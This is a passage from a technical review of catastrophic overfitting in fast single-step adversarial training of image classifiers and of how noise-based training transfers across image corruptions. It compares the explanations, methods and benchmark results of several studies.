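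In the middle range, they argue, the pattern is enough to classify a clean image but not an attacked one, so a robust network must combine it with features of the original photograph, which are harder to learn. A network trained with PGD on the same data combined them and did not collapse. With FGSM at β = 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, the network used both until about epoch 8, then lost its robustness and its accuracy on images without the pattern. It had come to rely on the pattern alone, as networks do from the start in ordinary training.

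Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tracked curvature, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian averaged over 100 training images. It rose steeply under both attacks before the collapse. It then levelled off under PGD but climbed to about 100 times the PGD value under FGSM. They conjecture that combining the two kinds of feature requires a more non-linear network, and that the extra curvature makes FGSM fail as a side effect. To test this, they removed every component of the photographs that overlapped with the patterns, so that a simple classifier could be robust using the patterns alone. Curvature stayed low, and FGSM training did not collapse at any setting they tried.

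Curvature follows the same course on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and removing the fine detail from those images raised the final PGD accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%. At 16/255, the same filtering left accuracy at 0.0%, so fine detail cannot be the whole cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) supports the general picture with a different measurement. After the collapse, a network had almost completely lost the features that several classes share, which it had used earlier in training.

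The added patterns also produced unusually strong gradient masking. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PGD could not find harmful perturbations after the collapse but AutoAttack could, so testing with PGD alone would have made the model look robust.

### Abnormal adversarial examples

Curvature is an average over many images, and the attack does not fail on all of them at once. In his doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Runqi Lin (2025) counts the individual failures. He calls a training example abnormal if its perturbation works against the purpose of the inner search and cannot mislead the classifier. The point at t = ε in the toy loss at the start of this section would be an abnormal example.

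One proposed explanation is a feedback loop. A slight distortion of the decision boundary makes a few examples abnormal, training on them distorts the boundary further, and more examples become abnormal. The main case is FGSM with a random start at 16/255, where abnormal examples already exist in the eighth epoch and training collapses in the ninth. A penalty that suppresses these examples prevents the collapse. This is better evidence for the loop than their count alone, which could rise simply because the attack is failing.

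The chapter first appeared as a NeurIPS 2023 paper. A later chapter, from an ICML 2024 paper, traces the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", parts of the network that make FGSM examples easy to classify without making the network robust. Small adaptive perturbations of the weights during training disrupt these shortcuts.

### Weight drift

Pan (2026), in the preprint *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a network's weights at short intervals through the collapse. He trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three seeds. In the example he plots, accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch.

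To see inside that epoch, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, together with their running average. After each batch, the average keeps 99.95% of its old value and takes 0.05% from the current weights. In the 100 batches around the collapse, the current weights changed as follows:

| | Before | After 100 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
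| Cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout, with a cosine of 0.75–0.83. In a rerun with checkpoints every 25 batches, the drop took about 75 batches. In three runs with measurements every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. Smoothing the curves may account for some of that lead, but the order suggests that the attack's direction degrades before the network becomes less robust.

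The collapsed network also exhibits gradient masking. Its measured accuracy rose to 86% under PGD with only three steps of 2/255, but it had no robustness left under ten steps. Testing with a weak multi-step attack can therefore miss the collapse.

Pan's central measurement concerns the path between the averaged weights w̄ and the current weights w:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

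He computed the training loss and the PGD accuracy along this line for twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after, rerunning the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level on every path. On the paths that ended in collapsed weights, PGD accuracy fell by 69–77% of its value, most steeply at α between 0.6 and 0.8. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss. Pan concludes that the weights drift across a plateau. The loss has almost no slope in the direction of the drift, so gradient descent does little to move them back.

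The loss may be less flat than the 7.5% change suggests. Pan trains with label smoothing of 0.4, which shifts part of the target probability to the wrong classes and so keeps the cross-entropy above roughly 1.5 however good the network is. Guessing all ten classes equally gives 2.3. If the loss were 1.8, a 7.5% change would be about 0.135, or a sixth of the range from 1.5 to 2.3. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM accuracy double during the collapse, which without smoothing would normally lower the training loss considerably.

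His explanation of why the average stays robust is weaker still. He argues informally that random drift grows with time in the weights but shrinks in their average. In a random walk, however, the squared displacements of the position and of its average both grow in proportion to the number of steps, and the average's is about a third as large. Drift in the average would shrink only if the weights fluctuated around a fixed point, and then they would not drift away either. A simpler explanation is that the average lags behind the weights, since new weights make up only 5% of it after 100 batches. Lag does not explain everything, because in seven of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from an earlier benchmark, the average did not collapse within 100 epochs. In the other four, it collapsed 6–24 epochs after the weights did.

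The proposed fix measures PGD accuracy on 1,000 validation images after each epoch and replaces the weights with their running average if accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value. This does not work well for plain FGSM training, the method that Pan analyzed. The weights drift in a steady direction, so their average drifts too, and the run ended at 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, no better than selecting the best averaged weights in the usual way.

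The reset works on a different method that Pan designed for it, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Without resets, this method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With them, none of the four collapsed, and AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45%. But the reset triggered in only one of those four runs, so the evidence that it rescues a collapsing network comes largely from one seed. On that seed, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, and the run ended at 7.94%.

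Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. In another run, validation accuracy stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared, and no trigger based on validation images would detect that loss.

### The backdoor account

A backdoor attack adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the trained network gives the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger appears. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) proposes that FGSM training can create something similar without an attacker. In this account, the perturbation comes to contain a pattern shared by all images of a class, and the network learns to predict the correct label from that pattern through a separate pathway from the one that processes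 the photograph.

Their clearest example is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 16/255, using FGSM-RS, which is FGSM with a random start. It ended with 80.80% accuracy on clean images, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under 10-step PGD. To test for a trigger, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a penalty for perturbations that resembled it. The penalty prevented the collapse, and final accuracy was 44.15% under FGSM and 33.99% under 10-step PGD. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 14.76%, so the PGD figure overstates the network's robustness, though the network did gain some.

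Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks contain unusually large weights relative to their layer's average. Penalising these outliers prevented the collapse in all three CIFAR-10 runs, whereas ordinary weight decay did not. One epoch of fine-tuning on clean images, a standard treatment for backdoors, also let a collapsed network return to stable training, although Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to come back.

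Some of their own data fit the trigger idea poorly. If perturbations carry the label, their distributions should differ between classes. They did before the collapse, but afterward the distributions for different classes overlapped almost completely. The researchers reply that the trigger makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their collapsed network classified 39.40% of clean images and 47.41% of FGSM examples correctly, as one would expect if the perturbation revealed the class. But it reached 52.36% on images with only the random starting noise, which contains no information about the class. The network seems to have adapted to noisy inputs in general, so its higher accuracy on FGSM examples does not show that the perturbation acts as a trigger.

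### Which experiments separate the explanations

Each account implies that a particular intervention should make a difference.

| Proposed cause | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow a range of perturbations (Wong and colleagues) | Confine PGD to corners, which should cause a collapse | No collapse |
| Misaligned gradients (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | Penalise misalignment | No collapse in their tests, but Zhao and colleagues report one at 16/255 in all three runs |
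| Features that must be combined (Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues) | Remove the overlap between features | No collapse |
| Abnormal examples (Runqi Lin) | Suppress them | No collapse at 16/255 |
| Weight drift (Pan) | Reset to the average | Fails for plain FGSM, works for a modified method |
| Trigger in the perturbation (Zhao and colleagues) | Penalise patterns shared within a class | No collapse |

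When a penalty prevents the overfitting, that is weak evidence for the theory behind it, because many different penalties do so. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that PGD training, GradAlign and the noise-based method N-FGSM all keep curvature low, and the penalties on abnormal examples, shared patterns and large weights may well do the same. Experiments that change only one part of the training are more informative. Restricting PGD to corners changes only the range of perturbations, and removing the overlap between features changes only the data.

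Curvature also rises in PGD runs that never collapse, which it should not do if it only followed a loss of robustness. Pan's finding that the attack direction fails before accuracy drops also suggests that curvature rises first. His own explanation, that random noise in the updates makes the weights drift, fits his data less well. All three seeds collapsed within three epochs of one another. Images that the network had classified by a small margin lost their robustness first, and the order was similar in a second, independently trained network (a rank correlation of 0.48). This regularity suggests that something systematic moves the weights, and the flat training loss may explain why nothing moves them back.

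The accounts also differ on where in the network the damage lies. In the four-filter network, one filter was responsible, while in the backdoor account the damage lies in a limited set of outlying weights. Pan restored the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most to their earlier values, but PGD accuracy on validation images rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The change therefore seems to be spread out in a deep network. This does not rule out the outlier theory, because Pan restored whole tensors rather than individual weights.

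The collapsed state is also not permanent. In the preprint *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested for a collapse every 20 batches and switched to PGD training for 20 batches at a time until the network had recovered. This made collapses much rarer. A better attack evidently restores the slope that FGSM's training loss lacks.

### Are narrow perturbations the cause?

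A lack of variety in single-step perturbations, in the sense Wong and colleagues had in mind, probably doesn't explain the overfitting. PGD confined to corners is restricted to just as few values, yet it trains a robust network. Zhao and colleagues also compared perturbations of images from the same class and found that those from FGSM training resembled one another less than those from PGD training, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. They still attribute the overfitting to the restricted directions of a single step, which is hard to reconcile with that measurement.

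FGSM tries only one point per image, chosen from the slope of the loss at the starting point, so training gets no information about the rest of the perturbation ball. This narrow search does not cause a collapse by itself. FGSM trained well for twenty epochs in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, and it never collapsed on data whose features did not need combining. On the best current evidence, the trigger is a rise in curvature that comes from the data and the network. The same rise occurs in PGD training, but PGD's perturbations follow the curve and the weight updates then flatten it. FGSM misses the harmful points, so the curvature keeps growing.

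Extra steps reduce this danger but don't always remove it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw two-step PGD collapse too, but only at larger budgets than FGSM. The 2026 preprint *SORA* describes catastrophic overfitting as more common in single-step training, without limiting it to that setting. With more steps, each one covers less distance before the attack recomputes the gradient. But if the budget is large enough or the loss surface curved enough, even two steps can jump over the harmful region.

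## Random starts and larger noise during training

FGSM always takes its gradient at the clean image and steps the same distance from it, so an obvious remedy is to shift the image at random first. Most single-step methods then follow one formula, which de Jorge and colleagues write as

$$\delta = \psi\Big(\eta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

η is random noise and α is the step size. The function ψ either clips each pixel to within ε of the clean image or leaves the perturbation unchanged. Four methods differ only in their choices of η, α and ψ.

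| Method | Noise on each pixel | Step α | Clipping at ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | ε | Not needed |
| R+FGSM | ε − α, up or down at random | Between 0 and ε | Not needed |
| RS-FGSM | Uniform between −ε and ε | Usually 1.25ε | Yes |
| N-FGSM | Uniform between −k and k, usually with k = 2ε | ε | No |

R+FGSM, from Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, splits the perturbation budget ε between random noise and an FGSM step. If each gets half, a pixel either changes by the full ε or returns to its original value. They reported that R+FGSM did not improve on FGSM. Wong and colleagues prevented the collapse at moderate budgets with a random start called RS-FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues then proposed N-FGSM for larger budgets.

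### What clipping removes

If the noise in RS-FGSM raises a pixel by 6/255 and the gradient step raises it by another 10/255, the total change is 16/255. Clipping to a budget of 8/255 leaves only 2/255 of the step. If the gradient had pointed the other way, the pixel would have ended 4/255 below its original value, and the step would have kept its full length. Averaged over all starting points, clipping shortens the 10/255 step to about 6.9/255. N-FGSM does not clip, so from the same start its step of 8/255 leaves the pixel 14/255 above its original value.

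Clipping removes more of the adversarial step when the noise is larger. With a step of 8/255 and noise of up to 8/255, clipping at 8/255 removes a quarter of the step on average. With noise of up to 16/255, it removes half, and the perturbation looks more like random noise. De Jorge and colleagues measured this shrinkage during training. They also found that clipping lowered robust accuracy at 8/255, and that the drop grew with the noise.

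### How N-FGSM trains

For each batch, N-FGSM adds a separate random value between −2ε and 2ε to every pixel. It computes the gradient at the noisy image, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and updates the weights on the result. This takes two gradient computations per batch, the same as FGSM.

The clip is omitted because the noise is treated as data augmentation, like a random crop, and not as part of the attack. The noisy image becomes a new training image, and the attack is applied around it with its full budget, so a pixel can end up 3ε from its original value, outside the threat model. The training loss is therefore not a lower bound on the worst-case loss inside the ball, whereas it is for FGSM and PGD.

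The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three seeds, for a PreActResNet-18 that de Jorge and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. GradAlign is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty on misaligned gradients.

| Budget | FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM | N-FGSM, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 65.99% | 65.65% | 66.06% | 88.36% |
| 6/255 | 54.00% | 53.99% | 53.94% | 84.56% |
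| 8/255 | 0.00% | 44.11% | 44.36% | 80.36% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 28.66% | 30.45% | 71.03% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 18.40% | 19.00% | 62.86% |

Up to 6/255, where FGSM does not collapse, the noise makes almost no difference. Its benefit here comes entirely from preventing the collapse.

The amount of noise needed depends on the budget and the network. Without clipping, larger noise prevented collapses that smaller noise did not, and noise of 2ε was enough in most settings. A wider network, WideResNet-28-10, needed 4ε at a budget of 16/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the same network did better with a shorter step than with more noise at budgets of 10/255 and 12/255.

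Training against a stronger attack does not replace the noise. When de Jorge and colleagues raised the training perturbation from 8/255 to 12/255 and kept the test perturbation at 8/255, RS-FGSM's accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts fell from 46.08% to 0.0%. The same change raised N-FGSM's accuracy under that attack from 48.12% to 50.23%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 80.58% to 71.46%.

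N-FGSM does not prevent the slower kind of overfitting that also affects multi-step training. On a 200-epoch schedule, its PGD accuracy peaked at 48.48% and fell to 36.56% by the end without a sudden collapse. GradAlign ended at 36.17%.

RS-FGSM is close to its limit at 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues list this budget among those at which it fails on CIFAR-10, although the 46.08% above is their own three-seed average at that budget. In *SORA*, its accuracy under 10-step PGD was 47.16% with PreActResNet-18 and 0.06% with WideResNet-28. With ResNet-18, the average was 15.95% with a standard deviation of 21.98, which is what three runs would give if two collapsed.

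### Why larger noise helps

Andriushchenko and Flammarion held that the random start in RS-FGSM does not matter in itself. In their view it helps because noise and clipping together make the perturbation shorter, and the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. GradAlign enforces this linearity directly by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

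The penalty's weight λ is 0.2 in the usual CIFAR-10 setting at 8/255. The penalty is computed from gradients, so minimizing it requires differentiating those gradients with respect to the model's parameters. Training therefore takes about three times as much compute as with FGSM.

De Jorge and colleagues object that N-FGSM uses larger perturbations than RS-FGSM and still does not collapse. If the noise and the gradient sign are independent, the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel at a budget of 8/255 is 8/255 for FGSM, about 7.1/255 for RS-FGSM and about 12.2/255 for N-FGSM. They suggest instead that strong noise smooths the loss surface, much as Bishop showed for small noise. In their plots, the surface is nearly linear after training with N-FGSM or GradAlign but has a sharp peak after FGSM or RS-FGSM. However, the plots come from the end of training, when the FGSM and RS-FGSM networks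 had already collapsed, so they do not show whether the peak appeared before or after the collapse.

FGSM overshoots because of curvature between the point where it takes the gradient and the point where it lands, so the distance between those points is also a better quantity to compare than total size. On each pixel, that distance is 8/255 for both FGSM and N-FGSM, and about 6.9/255 on average for RS-FGSM. A shorter distance can therefore explain why RS-FGSM lasts longer than FGSM, but not why N-FGSM does, since N-FGSM differs from FGSM only in where it starts.

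*SORA* offers a third explanation, that the network adapts to the particular distance the training attack moves, and calls this epsilon overfitting. One collapsed network, trained with FGSM at 8/255, classified 91.33% of test images correctly under FGSM at 5/255 but only 38.17% at 3/255. According to the paper, noise prevents this overfitting by varying the perturbation size, and doubling the noise range makes the space of possible starting points 2³⁰⁷² times larger for a CIFAR-10 image.

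The volume argument is weak because training visits a tiny fraction of either space. The noise also barely varies the distance the image moves along the FGSM direction. Noise of up to 16/255 changes a single pixel value by about 9/255, but over 3,072 pixel values the changes mostly cancel along any given FGSM direction. The average shift along that direction is typically about 0.17/255, so the image still lands very close to 8/255 along it. The noise can matter by changing the gradient, and therefore the step direction, or by smoothing the loss.

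The most useful evidence on this dispute is the same paper's search over N-FGSM's settings on PathMNIST, a dataset of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Single-step training collapses easily on this dataset.

| Noise k | Step α | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | 0.82% |
| 2ε | ε | 18.84% |
| 3ε | ε | 20.59% |
| 2ε | 2ε | 1.15% |
| 2ε | 0.75ε | 27.61% |
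| 2ε | 0.5ε | 37.08% |

With the step fixed at ε, doubling the noise helps a great deal, as de Jorge and colleagues would predict. With the noise fixed at 2ε, a shorter step helps even more, which supports Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Both effects seem real, and stronger noise allows a longer step before training collapses. These figures are a better measure of how far each network collapsed than of its robustness, since AutoAttack reduced the 18.84% to 1.90%. But on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset, halving the step lowered PGD accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%.

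### Noise drawn once and kept

All of these methods draw new noise each time they process an image. *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy* (Chernyak, Raj and colleagues, 2021) instead draws ten random perturbations for each training image before training starts, adds the noisy copies to the training set and never changes them. It uses no gradient step to choose the perturbations. If this worked as well as reported, neither fresh noise nor an attack would be necessary for robustness.

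The CIFAR-10 experiment used five networks trained on five sets of perturbations, with noise of up to 16/255 and an attack budget of 8/255. The table compares their results with the published figures for Mądry and colleagues' network.

| | Average of five | Best of five | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.56% | 92.07% | 87.30% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.41% | 55.51% | 45.80% |
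| PGD, 100 steps | 40.76% | 51.92% | 45.05% |

The claim of greater robustness depends on the best of the five networks. On average, the five are less robust than the adversarially trained network once PGD takes 100 steps. Their mean accuracy was 52.22% under seven steps and kept falling with more steps, while the standard deviation rose from 4.83 to 11.16. The adversarially trained network lost less than one point between 20 and 100 steps. The five networks' steep decline suggests that PGD had not finished finding harmful perturbations, so their true robust accuracy may be well below 40.76%.

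On SVHN, the best network with ten perturbations per image had 69.62% accuracy under 20 attack steps and 69.61% under 100. The accuracy may be this stable because the attack has converged or because of gradient masking. Random noise protects a linear model very little against coordinated changes to thousands of pixels, so accuracy this high without any attack in training should be checked with a test that does not rely on gradients. All the attacks behind these figures use gradients, so AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, would be a much better test.

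The main comparisons also don't show whether constant noise beats fresh noise, because they compare the method with adversarial training, not with the same noise redrawn every epoch. The choice should make little difference for a linear model. Each image has its own draws, so over a large training set their covariance is close to that of fresh noise and the penalty on the weights is nearly the same. A deep network, however, can memorise ten fixed copies of an image more easily than copies that keep changing. In the one comparison that varies the number of draws, the best SVHN network's accuracy under 100-step PGD was 69.61% with ten perturbations per image and 80.21% with 20. This improvement from more variety is, if anything, a reason to redraw the noise.

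### Better starting points and adaptive steps

Some methods replace the random start with a more informative one. FGSM-PGI, a prior-guided method, starts from gradient information accumulated over earlier training iterations, which requires extra memory to store.

Other methods change the step length. ATAS gives an image a shorter step when its recent gradients have been large. De Jorge and colleagues used a simpler method, multiplying the RS-FGSM perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1. This avoided the collapse at every budget they tested with PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The scaling makes the perturbation shorter and more varied, so the result fits either explanation.

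The method in *SORA*, also called SORA, estimates how far the step can go before the loss starts to fall. Suppose the loss is quadratic along the step. Let g be the gradient at the start, s the vector of its signs, and g′ the gradient after a trial step of size α. The loss is then highest at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - \dfrac{s^\top g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}}$$

The fraction in the denominator is the slope at the end of the trial step divided by the slope at the start. In the toy loss from the section on single-step training, 0.1 + 12(t/ε)(1 − t/ε), the slope is 12/ε at the clean image and −12/ε after the full FGSM step. The ratio is −1, so the formula gives α* = ε/2, where the loss peaks. If the ratio is 1 or more, the loss does not bend downwards and the method takes the longest allowed step.

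Computing g′ just to choose the step would add a gradient computation. SORA instead takes g′ from the backward pass that updates the weights and uses a running average of the ratio to set the step for the next batch. It also replaces the α in the numerator with the constant 0.02 and caps the step at 2ε. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and the chosen step.

With these settings and a budget of 8/255, the step shrinks only when the average ratio falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 this rarely happened after the first few batches, so SORA was effectively a random start followed by a random step on each pixel. On PathMNIST it kept adjusting the step. Turning off the random variation between pixels there barely changed PGD accuracy (45.56% with it, 45.35% without), while turning off the adaptive step lowered it to 17.23%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from choosing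 the right step size, although the paper presents both parts as evidence for variety.

The cosine between the same two gradients also gives early warning of a collapse. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Monitoring it takes almost no extra computation.

### Accuracy, cost and remaining collapses

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because the networks and training schedules differ. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs with three seeds. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the standard deviation over seeds after each AutoAttack figure.

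| Method | Clean images | AutoAttack | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 min | 1.39 GB |
| RS-FGSM | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 min | 1.39 GB |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 min | 1.39 GB |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 min | 2.01 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 44 min | 2.54 GB |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 min | 1.39 GB |

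N-FGSM matches GradAlign while taking about a third as long, and FGSM-PGI comes within one percentage point of PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, GradAlign took 599 minutes, longer than PGD's 476, and reached only 17.87% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM reached 18.79% in 136 minutes. FGSM-PGI reached 19.55%, close to PGD's 19.77%, but used 18.57 GB of memory, compared with 4.56 GB for N-FGSM.

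Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which PGD result one uses. On CIFAR-10, PGD training without weight averaging scored 44.33%, below N-FGSM. However, they describe weight averaging as standard for every method in the benchmark, so the fair comparison is with the averaged version, which no single-step method beat on CIFAR-10.

The benchmark also hides collapses because it keeps the checkpoint from each run with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD on validation images, which can come from before a collapse. This probably explains why it reports 37.28% for FGSM with a very small spread, whereas de Jorge and colleagues measured 0.00% at 8/255 over three seeds. The benchmark's figures are therefore a poor guide to accuracy at the end of training.

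Even this selection can pick a network that is not robust. ELLE, a method that penalises departures from a linear loss, averaged 50.74% under 10-step PGD with a standard deviation of 3.46. Under AutoAttack it averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27, which suggests that one run scored around 3%. The selection evidently kept a checkpoint with masked gradients.

The benchmark does not include SORA, but *SORA* compares the method with N-FGSM on several networks and datasets, including ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The comparison uses accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255.

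| Dataset and network | N-FGSM | SORA | PGD, 2 steps | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 43.95% | 43.83% | 42.30% | 46.15% |
| ImageNet-100, PreActResNet-18 | 15.52% | 18.56% | – | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28 | 16.58% | 14.31% | – | – |
| PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 1.90% | 35.54% | 40.84% | 50.70% |

SORA trails N-FGSM by more than two points on Tiny-ImageNet with the wider network, although the paper claims that SORA consistently matches or surpasses the best fast methods. Its advantage on PathMNIST is very large, but part of it may come from tuning. The researchers calibrated the constant 0.02 and the speed of the running average on PathMNIST, while N-FGSM ran with settings chosen for other datasets. SORA is also sensitive to the constant on PathMNIST, where raising it to 0.05 lowered PGD accuracy from 45.56% to 19.90%.

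N-FGSM's failure on PathMNIST still matters for training on unfamiliar data, because it could not be predicted from the settings that work on CIFAR-10. Two-step PGD is a simple alternative that takes three gradient computations per batch instead of two. It scored 1.5 points below SORA on CIFAR-10 but about 5 points above it on PathMNIST.

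## One noise type or one adversary in training, another at test

Random starts and larger noise prepare a network for stronger attacks of the kind it trained on. Blur, fog, sensor noise and compression also alter the images from a deployed camera, and no designer can list every such change in advance. A robust network therefore has to generalize from one kind of perturbation to others.

### Transfer from one noise type to another

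In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained nine networks, each on a single image condition, and tested every network on all nine conditions. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into 16 everyday categories, so random guessing is right 6.25% of the time. Each network was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, trained from scratch. The conditions included undistorted colour, greyscale, low contrast, blur, rotation and two kinds of pixel noise. Uniform noise adds a random value between −w and w to every pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a share p of the pixels, chosen at random, black or white.

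Each network beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. This training sometimes improved performance slightly on the other distortions and sometimes made it worse. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to people.

Training on more types of distortion did not fix this. Two more networks each trained on eight of the nine conditions, leaving out one of the two noise types. They did well on all eight but correctly classified only 11–14% of images with the left-out noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on uniform noise paired with each of the other conditions, and accuracy rose, even on a few distortions outside the training set. But these networks trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, and a network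 trained for 200 epochs on uniform noise alone also improved, so the longer training may explain most of the gain.

### The reply that the noise was too strong

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, objected that this noise was far stronger than theirs. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best. They tested on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. The table compares this network with an ordinary one and with one adversarially trained on small l-infinity perturbations.

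| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% | 21% |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise | 24% | 57% | 12% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% | 31% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% | 53% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | 56% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | 6% |
| Low contrast | 39% | 39% | 8% |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2% | 49.4% | 29.1% |
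| The 12 that are not noise | 42.3% | 47.1% | 32.0% |

Training on Gaussian noise more than doubled accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise, which contradicts the near-total failure to transfer between noise types that Geirhos and colleagues saw. Training on speckle noise, which is not among the 15 corruptions, raised accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise from 24% to 49% and on Gaussian noise from 29% to 55%. Transfer to other kinds of corruption was weaker. The three noise corruptions account for about three-fifths of the overall gain from training on Gaussian noise, and accuracy on fog and low contrast did not improve. AugMix, which blends several chains of simple image operations, reached 50.4% accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions, more than training on Gaussian noise did.

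The objection that the earlier noise was too strong is fair. Gaussian noise of strength 0.5 typically changes a pixel value by about 0.35 after clipping to the valid range. Geirhos and colleagues first reduced the images to 30% contrast, which makes the same amount of noise more harmful. Relative to the remaining contrast, their uniform noise exceeded 0.35 at four of its seven levels, and their salt-and-pepper noise did so at all seven. But Geirhos and colleagues also trained from scratch, with far fewer clean images, and any of these differences could have prevented the transfer. Rusak and colleagues also got worse results when they trained from scratch on Gaussian noise, and they did not repeat the earlier experiment with weaker noise.

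The gain from training with Gaussian noise also depends on the recipe. Ford and colleagues trained an InceptionV3 network from scratch with noise of random strength up to 0.4 on every image, and accuracy on ImageNet-C rose only from 38.8% to 42.7%. Rusak and colleagues later started from a pretrained network, fixed the strength at 0.4 and left half of each batch clean, which raised accuracy from 41.6% to 49.5%. They also found that on ResNet-50, a single strength of 0.5 gave higher accuracy on the corruptions that are not noise (47.1%) than a random choice among the five weaker strengths that ImageNet-C itself uses (45.2%). Training on the test's own range of noise strengths therefore transferred less well to its other corruptions than training on one well-chosen strength.

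### Adversarial Noise Training

Gaussian noise is a guess at what will be useful. Rusak and colleagues went on to replace the guess with a search, which they call Adversarial Noise Training (ANT). A second, much smaller network, the generator, learns the noise distribution that hurts the classifier most, while the classifier trains on noise drawn from it:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta,\, \mathrm{clip}(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

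φ stands for the generator's weights and p_φ for the distribution of noise it produces. PGD searches for a separate perturbation δ for each image. The generator doesn't take the image as input, so it can only find noise that is harmful on average.

The program draws a random normal value for every input value and passes these through the generator's four layers to produce noise. In the basic version, the layers use 1×1 convolutions, which process each pixel separately, so the noise is independent between pixels. The program then scales the noise to a fixed Euclidean length of 135, about the length of Gaussian noise of strength 0.5 after clipping. Without this limit, the generator could raise the classifier's loss just by making the noise larger. Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the loss and updating the classifier to lower it.

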